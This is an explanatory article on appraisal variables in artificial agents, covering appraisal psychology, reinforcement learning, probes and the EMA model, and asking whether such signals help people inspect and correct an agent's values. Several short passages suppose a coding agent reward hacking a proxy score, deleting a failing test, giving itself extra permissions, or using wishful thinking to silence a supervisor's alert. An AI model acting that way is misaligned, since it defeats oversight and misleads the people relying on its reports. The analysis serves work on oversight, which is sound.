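# Appraisal signals in artificial agents: do they make values easier to inspect and correct?

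## What is an appraisal, and what would it do inside an agent?

In psychology, an appraisal is a person's evaluation of an event against their goals. It covers whether the event matters, whether it helps or hurts, whether the person expected it, and what they can do about it. Psychologists have used appraisals since the 1960s to explain why the same event makes one person angry and another afraid. Engineers later borrowed the idea for artificial agents, which are programs that choose actions in pursuit of a goal. In such an agent, an appraisal is a named number that people can read while the agent runs. This might make it easier to find out what the agent is pursuing and to correct it. But whoever trains the agent might also start raising that number for its own sake.

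A user asks a coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs tests on its own, to fix a bug. The agent writes a fix and runs the tests, which fail for the fifth time. Suppose the agent appraises this failure on four scales from 0 to 1.

Goal relevance is how much an event, good or bad, matters to the agent's goals. Passing the tests is the whole task, so the failure scores perhaps 0.9, and a pass would have scored just as high. A notice in the same log about an unrelated package would score near zero. Goal congruence is whether the event helps or hinders the goals, and the failure scores 0.1.

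Expectedness is how probable the event was according to the agent's own predictions, the opposite of surprise. Before its first attempt, the agent might have predicted a 50% chance of passing. After four failures, it predicts a 10% chance that the next fix will pass, so the fifth failure has an expectedness of 0.9.

Coping potential, how far the agent can change the situation or adjust to it, is harder to define. The psychologists Ellsworth and Scherer (2003), in *Appraisal Processes in Emotion*, separate control (can anyone influence the event?) from power (can I?) and adjustment (can I live with the outcome, if necessary by changing my goals?). Suppose the bug is in a library that its maintainers could patch in an afternoon, but the agent has no permission to edit that library. It can still stop and report the obstacle to the user. Control is high, power is low and adjustment is fine, but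 a single coping score of 0.4 wouldn't show these differences. Researchers have also used quite different quantities to represent coping potential. *Modeling Induced Pleasure through Cognitive Appraisal Prediction via Multimodal Fusion* (2026), which concerns people watching videos, ties controllability to the number of feasible plans the observer considers. *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) uses the share of known threats that lie outside the agent's field of view.

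Each of these four numbers is an appraisal variable, which measures one aspect of how an event bears on an agent's goals. Its value depends on those goals as well as the event. For an agent whose task is to reproduce the bug, the same failed test has a goal congruence of 0.9 instead of 0.1. Because appraisals depend on goals, they could reveal something about an agent's values. But an agent may score an event as irrelevant either because none of its goals concern the event or because it has misread what the event will lead to, and the score is the same in both cases.

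Conflicting goals add to the difficulty. Ellsworth and Scherer point out that one event can serve one goal and obstruct another, and they leave open whether people then reach a single overall verdict. If the coding agent deleted the failing test, the test run would pass but the bug would remain. A single congruence score for that action would have to average the two effects or ignore one.

### Appraisal, emotion, mood and valence

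The psychologist Magda Arnold first used "appraisal" in this sense in 1960, for direct, intuitive evaluations of what a situation means for one's well-being. In 1966, Richard Lazarus divided the process into two parts. Primary appraisal covers what the situation implies for the person's well-being, including goal relevance and goal congruence. Secondary appraisal covers the person's ability to deal with it, or coping potential. Klaus Scherer proposed in 1984 that appraisals occur in sequence, usually starting with novelty, and that the emotional experience changes with each one. Appraisal theorists generally hold that the process is often automatic and unconscious.

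Theorists differ a little on the list of variables, but most agree on the core set given by Moors, Ellsworth and colleagues in *Appraisal theories of emotion*: goal relevance, goal congruence, certainty, coping potential and agency (who or what caused the event). Some theories add novelty, fairness or compatibility with norms. Psychologists dispute how well the approach has stood up to testing, but the basic observation behind it is easy to illustrate. Scherer and Moors (2018), in *The Emotion Process*, report a survey that asked more than 3,000 working adults how they would react to overhearing two friends say unpleasant things about them. About 43% chose anger, 38% sadness, 24% contempt and 14% good humour, with more than one answer allowed. The event was the same for everyone, so the difference has to come from how people interpreted it.

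*What are emotions?* (Scherer, 2005) defines an emotion as a short episode in which most or all of five systems change together: appraisal, bodily response, the tendency to act, outward expression and feeling. Appraisal sets off the episode. A coding agent that computes four numbers therefore has at most one of the five parts, and computing them doesn't require it to feel anything.

Moods are vaguer than emotions and last longer. Scherer describes them as diffuse, low-intensity states that can last for hours or days, often without an identifiable cause. Lazarus instead distinguished the two by what is appraised. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's summary of his view, an emotion follows from appraising a particular encounter, and a mood from appraising how things are going overall. On that view, a coding agent that kept a running average of goal congruence over a day's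 work would have something that functions like a mood.

Valence is pleasantness or unpleasantness, the one property researchers broadly agree all these states share. It carries less information than a set of appraisals. For example, rage and panic are both unpleasant, and both follow from events that obstruct a goal. In Ellsworth and Scherer's profiles, much of the difference between them is power, which is high in rage and very low in panic. Someone supervising an agent would care about the same difference, because they could be patient with an agent that judged it could fix a problem but would need to help one that judged it couldn't.

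Ellsworth and Scherer concede that psychologists have little concrete understanding of how the mind works out how relevant an event is to its goals, so anyone building an agent based on appraisal theory has to supply that calculation. Some builders have written it into symbolic architectures, which are programs that reason with explicit facts and rules, and others have started from reinforcement learning.

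### Reward, value and the temporal-difference error

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error (Sutton and Barto, *Reinforcement Learning*, 2018). After each action, the agent receives a reward, a number indicating how well it is doing. It learns to choose the actions that bring the most reward in the long run. For the coding agent, the reward might be 1 when all tests pass and 0 otherwise.

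A reward that comes only at the end gives an agent little guidance along the way, so many agents also learn a value function, V(s), which estimates the future reward the agent can expect from a given state s. Despite its name, the value function is a forecast of reward, not a list of what the agent values. A discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes distant rewards count for less than near ones.

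The agent improves its forecast by checking it one step later. It was in state s, it received the reward r, and it is now in state s'. The gap between what it predicted and what it finds is the temporal-difference error:

δ = r + γV(s') − V(s)

Suppose γ is 0.9. Just before the first test run, the coding agent estimates its prospects at 0.68. The tests fail, the reward is 0, and the agent values its new state at 0.4. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.68, or −0.32. By the fifth run, its estimate is 0.18 before the failure and 0.1 after it, so the error is 0.09 − 0.18, or −0.09.

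The fifth failure blocks the goal as completely as the first, but the error is less than a third as large because the agent had mostly predicted it. A temporal-difference error therefore combines goal congruence and expectedness in one signed number, and it leaves out whether the agent can do anything about the situation. In *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*, a survey of 52 papers, Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017) found several systems that treat a positive error as happiness and a negative one as unhappiness. An agent with separate appraisal variables would record goal congruence and expectedness as two values instead of one.

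### Probes and steering

Large language models need a different approach, because nothing in their code is called "coping potential". A builder can add a separate module that computes it, or look for something like it in the network's internal activity, the long lists of numbers the network produces as it processes text.

A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that detects a concept from this activity. To build one for coping potential, a researcher would collect a few thousand situations, label each as solvable or hopeless, record the network's activity on each, and fit a weighted sum of the recorded numbers that separates the two groups. If the same weighted sum also separates situations left out of the fitting, the activity contains the information, though the network may not use it.

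Steering tests whether the model uses a direction in its internal activity. The researcher adds or subtracts that direction while the model runs and watches for a change in behaviour. If pushing along the "hopeless" direction makes the coding agent give up after two attempts when it normally tries eight, the direction has some effect on persistence. A hard enough push will also disturb other things, so a change in behaviour is stronger evidence that the direction affects behaviour than it is evidence of what the direction represents.

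### What the number is for

Four agents could compute identical appraisals of the failed test and use them in different ways. In one, coping potential is a readout, a signal that people or monitors read but that doesn't reward or adjust the agent. The value, 0.4, goes into a log, and a supervisor gets an alert if it drops below 0.2. Deleting the log would not change the agent's behavior.

Another agent uses the same number as a modulator, which adjusts how the agent works without being its reward. Training still rewards this agent only for passing tests. When coping potential falls, the agent stops patching and rereads the specification, or tries fixes it had ranked lower.

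Or the number can be a reward term. The designer adds it to the task reward, typically as a weighted sum:

total reward = task reward + φ₁ζ₁ + φ₂ζ₂ + …

Each ζ is an appraisal variable, and each φ is the weight the designer gives it. The added part is an intrinsic reward, which the agent computes from its own internal quantities instead of from success at the task. The agent therefore learns to bring about whatever situations score well on the appraisal.

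Finally, people can use an appraisal to correct the agent. Suppose the user has told the agent to leave the test files alone, and the agent gives a planned edit to those files a goal relevance of 0.05. An engineer who spots this could fix the calculation or override that one number. Either correction changes the agent's behavior only if something downstream depends on the number. If the number is just a readout, overwriting it changes only the log, although the odd value may still lead the engineer to the fault that produced it.

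Moerland and colleagues sort the functions of emotion in learning agents into five groups, according to where the emotion enters the learning loop. Their "reward modification" group matches the reward term above and includes a large share of the systems they found. In the "meta-learning" and "action selection" groups, emotion acts as a modulator. One meta-learning system ties fear to the learning rate and anger to the randomness of the agent's choices, while some action selection systems switch behaviours when frustration is high.

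"State modification" also counts as a modulator, though an unusual one, because it makes the emotion part of the agent's representation of its situation. The agent then learns separately what to do when the emotion is present, as the social robot Maggie did when it learned fear-specific values for its actions. Inspecting such an agent takes an extra step because it learns its rule for responding to fear in training, whereas an inspector can look up a rule that a designer wrote to link fear to the learning rate.

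The last group in the survey, "epiphenomenon", covers emotions that are only readouts, with no effect on learning or behaviour. Moerland and colleagues argue that these can still be useful because they can communicate the agent's internal state to people, but note that researchers had seldom tested whether they do. More recently, *Intelligent Agents with Emotional Intelligence* (2025) describes robots that turn temporal-difference errors into emotional expressions so that human instructors can follow their learning more easily. The survey has no separate group for correction, and was mainly about making agents learn faster and robots communicate better.

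An appraisal signal can also move from one of these uses to another over an agent's life. If developers retrain the coding agent whenever its coping potential score looks bad, and keep whichever version scores better, they are selecting for a better score. The score began as a readout but now works much like a reward, even though no code adds it to the agent's reward.

### The hope and the worry

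The case for building appraisals into agents is partly that they would summarise a lot of activity in a few numbers. A modern network's internal activity consists of many thousands of numbers at every step, most of which mean nothing to a human reader. Appraisals would reduce these to about six. Their names would also be partly familiar, since anyone who has been stuck on a problem knows roughly what low coping potential is. And they should carry over from one task to the next. Moerland and colleagues call appraisals "domain independent". Relevance to a goal can be defined for a maze or a software bug, for example, while "number of failing tests" is useless outside programming. *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* turns these advantages into design rules. It uses six appraisals, each scaled from 0 to 1. The agent must be able to compute each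 one as it runs, from quantities it already has, and each must match a construct that psychologists recognise.

The worry is that each of the same six numbers could become a proxy target, a measurable quantity that a person or training process optimises in place of what the designer wants. Training an agent against a proxy can lead to reward hacking, in which the agent scores well in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. A coding agent rewarded for high coping potential could favour easy bugs or give itself more permissions than the job needs. One rewarded for expectedness could run the same broken fix a sixth time, because it can predict the result almost perfectly.

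## How did earlier affective architectures compute appraisals?

These architectures grew out of a theory of interruption. In 1963, the psychologist Ulric Neisser complained that computer models of thinking left out emotion and lacked the mix of motives behind almost everything people do. Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, tried to fill this gap in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967). He assumed that the brain can do only a few things at a time. Such a processor can still serve many goals by queuing them, but it needs rules for when to switch from one to the next. It might stop working on a goal when it has reached it, when the result is good enough, when time runs out ("impatience"), or when its methods have failed ("discouragement"), as when a coding agent gives up after five failed fixes.

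Because a queue is too slow for emergencies, Simon added an interrupt system that monitors for urgent events while the main work continues and sets that work aside when one occurs. Loud noises, hunger and anxious memories can all trigger it. Simon identified this mechanism with emotion. He thought it was mostly useful, as when a trained soldier hears approaching aircraft and starts a practised routine, but harmful when repeated interruptions disrupt the response itself. He also expected interruptions to fade with practice, as when a cyclist who once kept breaking off conversations to watch the road rarely needs to after gaining experience.

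An inspector could learn from a log of interruptions what an agent treats as urgent, but not which goal was at stake or whether the agent could do anything about the problem.

Aaron Sloman, a philosopher who worked on AI, looked more closely at how motives compete. He distinguished a motive's importance from its insistence, which is its power to get past the filters that protect attention. A trivial worry can be more insistent than an important duty. Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987) place Simon and Sloman in one tradition, in which emotions are disturbances that accompany interruptions and conflicts among goals. But Sloman thought emotions were control states that emerge when many mechanisms interact, with no separate emotion module. If he was right, an engineer can't read an agent's fear from a single variable in the program and would have to infer it from what keeps taking over the agent's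 attention.

### Rules from goals to emotions

The 1988 book *The Cognitive Structure of Emotions*, by Andrew Ortony, Gerald Clore and Allan Collins, offered a model that was easier to program. In this model, usually called OCC, an agent judges events against its goals, people's actions against its standards, and objects against its attitudes (its likes and dislikes). Rules map these judgements to 22 types of emotion. An event that helps a goal produces joy, and one that might later hurt a goal produces fear. Someone else's action that violates a standard produces reproach, or anger if it also hurts one of the agent's goals.

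OCC's rules start from an event already judged good or bad, and the model leaves the programmer to decide how to make that judgment. Clark Elliott's Affective Reasoner, an early program based on OCC, used rules written for each domain. Gratch and Marsella, in *Evaluating a General Model of Emotional Appraisal and Coping*, give the example of a football match, where a goal is desirable if the agent favours the team that scored. That rule is easy to inspect, but it doesn't cover other situations, so each new domain needs more rules.

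FAtiMA has a similar problem. João Dias and Ana Paiva developed this architecture for the characters in FearNot!, a program that teaches children about bullying. A scenario's author writes reaction rules that specify, for instance, how undesirable it is for a certain character to be pushed. FAtiMA also computes hope and fear from a character's plans, based on how likely a plan is to work and how much its goal matters. An inspector can therefore see which rule or plan produced an emotion, but can trace an emotion produced by a reaction rule only as far as a number that the scenario's author typed in.

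The Ethical Emotion Generation System (EEGS) is a more recent model for social robots and virtual agents (Ojha, Vitale and Williams, 2020, *EEGS*). It stores each event as a record of who did what to whom and when, such as "Paul kicked David on 30 December 2017 at 10:30". A memory module holds the agent's goals, standards, attitudes and past events, and several processes then compute the appraisal variables in parallel. But the initial score for whether an event is good or bad comes from data the researchers collected from people about specific scenarios, rather than from the system's own computation.

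In EEGS, the agent's goals, standards and attitudes change as it interacts with others, so an inspector can't rely only on the values its designers wrote at the start. When emotions conflict, a final module uses ethical reasoning to settle on one socially acceptable state. An inspector who saw only that state would miss the conflict.

Ojha and colleagues call their model "transparent", mainly meaning that they published its formulas. That is useful because researchers tend to document such models too poorly for others to reuse or compare them, according to Smith's (2023) thesis on emotion in video game characters, *Start Your EM(otion En)gine*.

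### EMA's causal picture

EMA, short for "emotion and adaptation", uses the agent's plans to compute whether an event is good or bad. Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch developed it at the University of Southern California, partly for the simulated people in a military training exercise. It runs on Soar, a general architecture for programs that reason with rules.

The model in *EMA* (Marsella and Gratch, 2009) centres on a "causal interpretation", which is a diagram of past events, the present state of the world and possible future events. Links show which actions bring about or block which states. States have utilities, which measure how much the agent wants or dislikes them, and future states and actions have probabilities. Planning, perception and other reasoning processes keep the diagram up to date.

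EMA then appraises by quickly reading the diagram. It attaches an appraisal frame to every statement in the diagram, such as "the bird is approaching", and fills in the frame's values by rule. A statement is relevant if it has some utility or affects something that does. Desirability is EMA's name for goal congruence. The frame also records likelihood, expectedness and who deserves the credit or blame. Controllability is whether the agent has an action that could change the outcome, and changeability is whether another agent has one.

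The names of appraisal variables can mislead in EMA too. An event has low expectedness only when no action the agent knows about could have caused it. Under this definition, someone who buys a lottery ticket expecting to lose would not be surprised to win, because buying a ticket is a known way to win.

### One event with numbers

Gratch and Marsella give the example of an agent whose friend moves away. The agent has a goal called "affiliation", with a utility of 100. The friend's departure makes this goal false, but the agent has a 66% chance of making it true again by joining a club.

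Gratch and Marsella, in *Technical Details of a Domain-independent Framework for Modeling Emotion*, give the formulas. The probability that a planned action will have its effect is:

P(effect) = P(effect if the agent acts) × P(agent intends to act) × P(preconditions hold)

If joining has no preconditions and the agent is undecided, with a 0.5 probability of intending to join, the chance of restoring affiliation is 0.66 × 0.5, or 0.33. Once the agent commits to joining, the chance rises to 0.66.

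EMA now fills in two frames. The departure has a desirability of −100 and has certainly happened, so it produces sadness with an intensity of 100. It can also produce anger if the agent blames the friend and has some control over the outcome. Joining the club has a desirability of +100 and a likelihood of 0.66, so it produces hope with an intensity of 66. The formulas set coping potential in this frame to the probability that the plan works, which is also 0.66.

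The agent now faces a threat, a 40% chance that the club will close. If it closes, the agent has a 50% chance of finding another way to make friends, which EMA calls the repair probability.

P(goal) = P(plan works) × [1 − P(threat)] + P(repair) × P(threat)

That gives 0.66 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4, or about 0.60. The threat gets its own frame, with a coping potential of 0.5 and 40 units of fear. Gratch and Marsella deliberately kept fear separate from hope in EMA, because a single expected utility would hide the difference between an agent with strong hopes and fears and one that hardly cares. Scoring each effect separately is also one way to handle an event that helps and hinders at once.

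Finally, EMA works out how much to care about the steps along the way. It borrows from Sloman the distinction between intrinsic utility, which a state has for its own sake, and extrinsic utility, which it gets from the goals it serves. For a step s, EMA adds up the following amount over every goal g that the step helps to reach:

utility of g × P(g) / P(s) × [1 − P(repair of s)]

Ignoring the threat again, suppose the agent needs a free evening to join the club and has a 90% chance of getting one. The chance of reaching the goal is then 0.9 × 0.66, or 0.594, and dividing by 0.9 gives 0.66. If the agent has an 80% chance of finding another evening, the value of this evening is 100 × 0.66 × 0.2, or about 13. If the chance of finding another is only 10%, the value is about 59. An agent with the 10% chance would be far more upset to lose the evening than one with the 80% chance, even if both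 want friends equally.

### Tracing an appraisal back to a goal

Because EMA derives these utilities from named goals, a reader can trace them back to those goals. In an example from the technical report, a simulated doctor called Dr. Tom becomes distressed if a patient's morphine is approved. The diagram shows that the approval has no utility of its own but is linked to two further states, ending suffering and hastening death, and that Dr. Tom gives the second a strongly negative utility. Without these links, his distress might look like a dislike of morphine or a lack of interest in the patient.

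That is close to what someone inspecting an agent's values would want, and it also shows where to make a correction. An engineer who thinks the doctor gives too much weight to hastening death can change that utility, and the appraisals that depend on it will change too. Soar's rules support this directly, because Soar withdraws a conclusion when a condition behind it stops being true. Overwriting the distress score instead would achieve little, since EMA would compute it again from the same diagram.

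A reader can also trace why emotions change over time. Marsella and Gratch were filming actors for a study of gestures when a pigeon flew in through the window. In 2.6 seconds, one actor seemed to go from surprise to fear, raised an umbrella as if to hit the bird, and then showed concern for it. They rebuilt the episode in EMA. At first, the bird is too close for the simulated actor to hit, so controllability is low and the threat of injury produces fear. She backs away. After 300 milliseconds, the statement that the bird is within striking distance becomes true, controllability rises, and the fear becomes anger. The change in that one statement explains the change in emotion.

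EMA's mistakes can be traced in the same way. When the bird gets caught in another actor's hair, EMA predicts anger, but the real actor looked concerned. EMA predicts anger because the injury is undesirable, someone else caused it, and the agent can do something about it. The model has no rule for feeling afraid on another's behalf.

All this depends on a lot of manual work. Marsella and Gratch wrote the list of possible statements and actions, decided which outcomes the agent would like or dislike, and marked running away as a way to avoid the attack. The model had no general way to infer what the bird intended, so they added a special rule that introduces a possible attack. They also set how long each action takes, and acknowledge that this gave them considerable freedom to fit the model to the video. Appraisals are easy to trace to goals partly because the same people named both.

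Mood makes an emotion slightly harder to trace to its cause. EMA sums the intensity of hope across all its frames, squashes the total to between 0 and 1, and adds the result to the intensity of each hopeful frame. It treats other emotions similarly. Part of an agent's fear about one event may therefore come from something unrelated, so an inspector needs to see the intensity before and after this adjustment.

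### Coping by changing the plan, the belief or the goal

EMA's appraisals are modulators, since they determine which of the agent's reasoning processes run next. The agent attends to the most intense of the frames it has just used, and picks a coping strategy to preserve what is good about the situation or overturn what is bad. Some of the twelve strategies act on the world, such as making a plan, asking for help, making amends or getting out of the way. Others change the agent's internal state. The agent can lower the utility of a goal it is failing to reach ("distancing"), drop its intention to pursue the goal ("resignation"), stop monitoring bad news, or shift the blame. It can also raise the probability it assigns to a good outcome, or lower the probability of a bad one, without new evidence ("wishful thinking").

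Marsella and Gratch included these strategies because they wanted to model people, who use them. The strategies are alarming in an agent that someone has to supervise. Suppose a coding agent estimates that its next fix has a 0.1 probability of passing the tests, and its supervisor gets an alert whenever its coping potential is below 0.2. Under EMA's formulas, its coping potential is also 0.1, which triggers the alert. A few rounds of wishful thinking then raise the estimate to 0.3. Hope and coping potential both rise, and the alert stops even though the bug is still there.

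EMA favors planning and acting when the agent has high control, and wishful thinking when control is low. Its appraisal readings therefore become least reliable when the agent has little control, which is when a supervisor most needs them.

Distancing creates a different problem because it changes the goal itself. If the agent lowers the utility of passing the tests from 100 to 50, its distress about failing them also halves. An inspector who then looks up the goal's utility will find 50, but cannot tell from that number whether a designer chose it or the agent lowered it after a run of failures.

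EMA receives no reward for better appraisals, although a later Soar agent did learn from such a reward. EMA's coping rules trace a bad appraisal back to whatever in the diagram produced it, and change that. If these rules can change beliefs and utilities, the agent can improve its appraisals without improving the world. Even a good strategy has a little of this effect. In the club example, merely forming the intention to join doubled the agent's hope from 33 to 66, though the higher number is justified if the agent follows through.

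A designer could allow coping to change plans but not beliefs or utilities. The agent would still need to revise its beliefs in response to new evidence, so the program would have to record the reason for each revision. That is feasible in EMA, where belief updates are separate, named operations.

### Does EMA match what people feel?

The emotion names in these models help an inspector only if the quantities they label behave roughly as people expect from the words. Gratch and Marsella tested this more than most builders did. Whether appraisal theory describes people correctly is a separate question.

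Their first comparison, in *Evaluating a General Model of Emotional Appraisal and Coping*, used a clinical stress questionnaire that describes situations developing in three phases and comes with a profile of how healthy adults typically respond. In one kind of situation, the person has already suffered a loss but might reverse it, like the friend's departure, and in the other, a loss is approaching. Gratch and Marsella encoded both as EMA diagrams with a goal worth 100. They changed the chance of reversing the loss from 66% to 33%, and then to either 0 or 100%. They changed the probability of the approaching loss from 50% to 75%, and then to either 0 or 100%.

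The evaluation tested EMA against nine trends from the questionnaire. EMA fully reproduced seven and partly reproduced two, but one of the seven, a difference in perceived control, was built into the scenarios. As the chances of success fell, the model moved from acting and seeking information to distancing and suppressing information, as the profile predicted. People should be sadder about the approaching loss, but EMA showed more sadness about the one that had already happened.

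Gratch and Marsella explained that EMA produced only fear until the loss arrived because they had used OCC's definition of distress, an undesired event that has occurred, for sadness. They also explained that EMA computed no control over the approaching loss because the only action in the diagram that affected it belonged to someone else. These explanations are better evidence that EMA is readable than the seven matches are that it is realistic. The questionnaire describes its situations abstractly, and Gratch and Marsella admit that they had a lot of freedom in encoding them. They also compared EMA with average trends, which may not describe any particular person.

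In a later experiment, reported in *Assessing the validity of appraisal-based models of emotion*, Gratch, Marsella and colleagues (2009) recruited 107 people in Los Angeles to play Battleship, in which two players try to sink each other's hidden ships. Their opponent, whom they believed to be another participant, worked for the researchers, watched their board through a hidden camera and controlled the hits and misses. About half the participants won. Participants rated their emotions, and how likely and desirable winning was, at three points: at the start, when one side had lost three of its four ships, and at the end.

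The researchers analysed 101 of these people and compared several formulas for emotional intensity. Multiplying utility by probability, as EMA does for hope and fear, fit best. On a scale where 1 is a perfect fit, it scored 0.93 for hope, 0.92 for fear, 0.83 for sadness and 0.80 for joy. Adding the two scored 0.60 for hope and 0.30 for fear. A formula based on the latest change in probability fit worse than a flat line, though it has done well in other studies where people learn the result of a gamble all at once. Of the models the researchers surveyed, only EMA and FearNot! were consistent with the results.

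This is decent support for one part of EMA, the step from utility and probability to intensity. But EMA's builders ran the study, so the support isn't independent. They also fitted the formulas' adjustable parameters to the averages of four groups of players, which are smoother than individual answers. The players supplied their own utilities and probabilities, so the experiment didn't test whether EMA would have derived the same ones from a diagram of the game.

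The researchers used the same games to test EMA's coping strategies. Players who were losing came to care less about winning, as distancing predicts, and there was weaker evidence that they tried less hard. But they didn't engage in wishful thinking. Losers who had most wanted to win were, if anything, slightly more pessimistic about their chances (a correlation of −0.23, which could be due to chance). Among winners, wanting to win did seem to raise their estimates of their chances (a correlation of 0.46). Perhaps a board game for ten dollars matters too little for players to deceive themselves about losing. The researchers also warned that, without some limit on how far beliefs can shift, an agent could convince itself that an inevitable event won't happen.

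## How well does appraisal theory hold up in psychology?

Appraisal theorists make two main claims. The first is that how someone evaluates an event helps predict what they will feel. There is plenty of evidence for this, though the relationship is fairly loose. The second is that the evaluation causes the rest of the emotion. Psychologists still disagree about this, and some doubt that anger and fear are scientific categories at all.

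### How strongly appraisals and emotions go together

In 1985, the psychologists Smith and Ellsworth asked people to recall times when they had felt each of 15 emotions, and to rate those experiences on a set of proposed appraisals. They found six independent dimensions in the ratings, and the emotions varied systematically along each: pleasantness, anticipated effort, certainty, how much attention the situation drew, whether the person or someone else was responsible and in control, and whether circumstances were in control.

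These six only partly match the coding agent's four scores. None of them is goal relevance, certainty is the closest to expectedness, and the fifth combines control with blame.

Hundreds of studies followed. Yeo and Ong (2024) pooled 309 of them in *Associations between cognitive appraisals and emotions*, a meta-analysis covering 47 appraisals, 63 emotions and 853 pairings of the two. Three-quarters of the links that theorists had predicted were statistically significant, with an average correlation of 0.33. Yeo and Ong also found many links that nobody had predicted, and these averaged 0.27. Some of those may be flukes, since testing hundreds of pairings will produce a few by chance. But theorists seem to have been better at recognizing that appraisals matter than at working out which ones matter for which emotion.

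Yeo and Ong call a correlation of 0.33 a moderate-to-large effect, but it is only modestly useful for inferring one person's emotion from one appraisal. If both scores follow a bell curve, a person who is above average on the appraisal has about a 61% chance of being above average on the emotion, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

The evidence is much stronger for some appraisal variables than for others. In the supplement to their meta-analysis, Yeo and Ong report that goal congruence has a correlation of 0.56 with joy and −0.29 with anger, but its link with fear (−0.12) could be due to chance. Expectedness has a correlation of −0.49 with surprise, based on only two studies, and 0.00 with anger, although Scherer had predicted a link. Yeo and Ong could use only 251 of the 671 reports they found, because the rest lacked the statistics they needed.

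### Can a feeling come first?

In 1980, the psychologist Robert Zajonc argued that people can like or fear something before they have thought about it. If so, appraisals may come too late to cause the emotion. Someone who jumps at a loud bang doesn't seem to have considered their goals first.

Lazarus replied that an appraisal doesn't have to be slow, conscious or reasoned. Kappas (2006) makes the same point in *Appraisals are direct, immediate, intuitive, and unwitting…and some are reflective…*, and argues that Zajonc's article gave many readers the wrong idea of what appraisals are. Agnes Moors, in *Flavors of Appraisal Theories of Emotion*, explains that appraisal theorists allow almost any mechanism to produce an appraisal. A person might combine several pieces of information on the spot, or a stimulus might trigger appraisals stored from an earlier occasion. On this view, the person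 who jumped did appraise the bang, but very quickly.

This is a reasonable answer to Zajonc, but it makes the causal claim harder to test. Moors, a psychologist at KU Leuven who has long worked on appraisal theory, admits that researchers can't observe appraisals directly and have to infer them from people's responses. Most appraisal theorists also accept that emotions can have other causes, such as direct brain stimulation or imitating someone else. Finding fear with no sign of an appraisal therefore wouldn't refute their theory.

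### Cause, part or justification?

In *Appraisal theories*, on the website for her book *How Emotions Are Made*, Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist and prominent critic of traditional emotion theories, describes reading a comic passage about waking up with bad breath. She laughed so hard that water came out of her nose, while her husband's reaction was "meh". An appraisal theorist would say that they appraised the passage differently. But unless someone can measure the appraisals separately from the reactions, this only repeats that they reacted differently.

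One version of this circularity is easy to fix. Lazarus counted appraisal as both part of an emotion and its cause. Moors (2017) objects in *Integration of Two Skeptical Emotion Theories* that a part can't cause the whole. Theorists can avoid this objection by claiming only that appraisal causes the other parts, such as the urge to act, the bodily response and the feeling.

Self-reports are a more serious problem. Brian Parkinson and others worry that people don't know in much detail what led to their feelings. When they answer a questionnaire, they may rely on common beliefs about emotions, such as "people get angry when someone wrongs them". A correlation between blame and anger would then be evidence of what people believe about anger rather than what causes it. Someone who is already angry may also justify the anger by deciding that the event mattered a lot and was somebody's fault.

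Experiments reduce this problem because the researcher changes the appraisal, for example by insulting the participant, instead of only asking about it. Yeo and Ong compared experiments with correlational studies, which measure appraisals and emotions as they occur. The experimental figures below are approximate, calculated from the differences Yeo and Ong report.

| Link | Correlational studies | Experiments |
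|---|---|---|
| Guilt and blaming oneself | 0.37 (18 studies) | above 0.7 (3 studies) |
| Anger and goal relevance | 0.32 (18) | about 0 (5) |
| Anger and coping potential | −0.31 (18) | about 0 (5) |
| Anger and personal control | −0.19 (26) | about +0.3 (4) |
| Fear and personal control | −0.29 (10) | about −0.2 (3) |

The link between guilt and self-blame gets stronger in experiments, which is good evidence that self-blame helps cause guilt. But the link between anger and goal relevance disappears in experiments, as we would expect if people got angry first and then decided that the event had mattered.

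Angry people report less control than others, yet giving people control in experiments seems to make them angrier. Perhaps people in daily life often get angry about things they couldn't prevent. The experiments fit the usual hypothesis that people feel anger at setbacks they can control and fear at those they can't. But each figure comes from only three to five experiments and could change.

In the correlational studies, low coping potential was associated with anger (−0.31) at least as strongly as with fear (−0.24, from seven studies), so it may be hard to tell a "rage" state from a "panic" state by looking at coping potential.

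Another approach is to check whether appraisals or feelings come first. *The Dynamic Interplay between Appraisal and Core Affect in Daily Life* describes a study in which people repeatedly reported their appraisals and feelings. When participants judged an event advantageous, or felt able to cope with it emotionally, their feelings tended to become more pleasant by the next report. Judging an event relevant to their goals didn't lead to higher arousal, although the researchers had predicted it would. The order is some evidence that appraisals cause feelings, but something else, such as a good night's sleep, could have improved both the appraisal and the later mood.

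Some appraisal theorists have given up the claim that appraisals cause emotions. According to Moors, they include Clore and Ortony, two of the three people who created the OCC model, which many programmers have used. These theorists still think appraisals describe which situations go with which emotions. Moors finds this puzzling, because some mental process must lead from the situation to the feeling.

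### Do emotions have signatures?

Barrett also questions what appraisals are supposed to explain. As a constructionist, she thinks people construct an emotion by categorising their bodily state and situation. Someone whose heart is racing before a speech might categorise this as fear or as excitement. On this view, no bodily pattern occurs in every case of fear and only in fear.

Moors's review concludes that the evidence for bodily responses specific to each basic emotion is "weak to nonexistent". Facial expressions aren't reliable signs of particular emotions either, since people smile when they are proud, embarrassed or in pain as well as when they are happy. There is also some evidence that emotion concepts affect what people perceive. Barrett and colleagues had participants repeat an emotion word either three times or 30 times, which makes a word temporarily lose its meaning. Those who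 repeated it 30 times were worse at recognising that emotion in faces.

Defenders of basic emotions reply that laboratory emotions may be too weak to produce the full pattern, that people often mix or suppress emotions, and that each emotion is a family of variants. Each reply is plausible, but together they would explain away almost any negative result.

A better reply from appraisal theorists is that some of their theories don't need signatures. Moors divides the theories into two kinds. In discrete theories, such as those of Lazarus and Roseman, a person sums up a pattern of appraisals as a single theme. For example, an event that is relevant, harmful and hard to control amounts to danger, danger produces fear, and fear brings the urge to flee. These theorists treat the link between a pattern and its emotion as the same in every culture.

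In dimensional theories, such as Scherer's, each appraisal separately affects what the person is inclined to do. Goal relevance makes the urge stronger, and goal congruence determines whether the person is inclined to approach or avoid. Control affects whether the person tries to change the situation or adapts to it. Appraisals can combine in endless ways, and most combinations have no name. The links between appraisals and inclinations can also vary between people and cultures.

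Moors explains the two positions with an analogy from chemistry. Chemists kept "water" as a scientific category because they found that all water is H₂O. Air is a mixture, so they studied its ingredients instead. Discrete theorists expect emotion to be like water, while constructionists think it is more like air. Barrett's objection is a serious problem for discrete theories but a minor one for dimensional theories.

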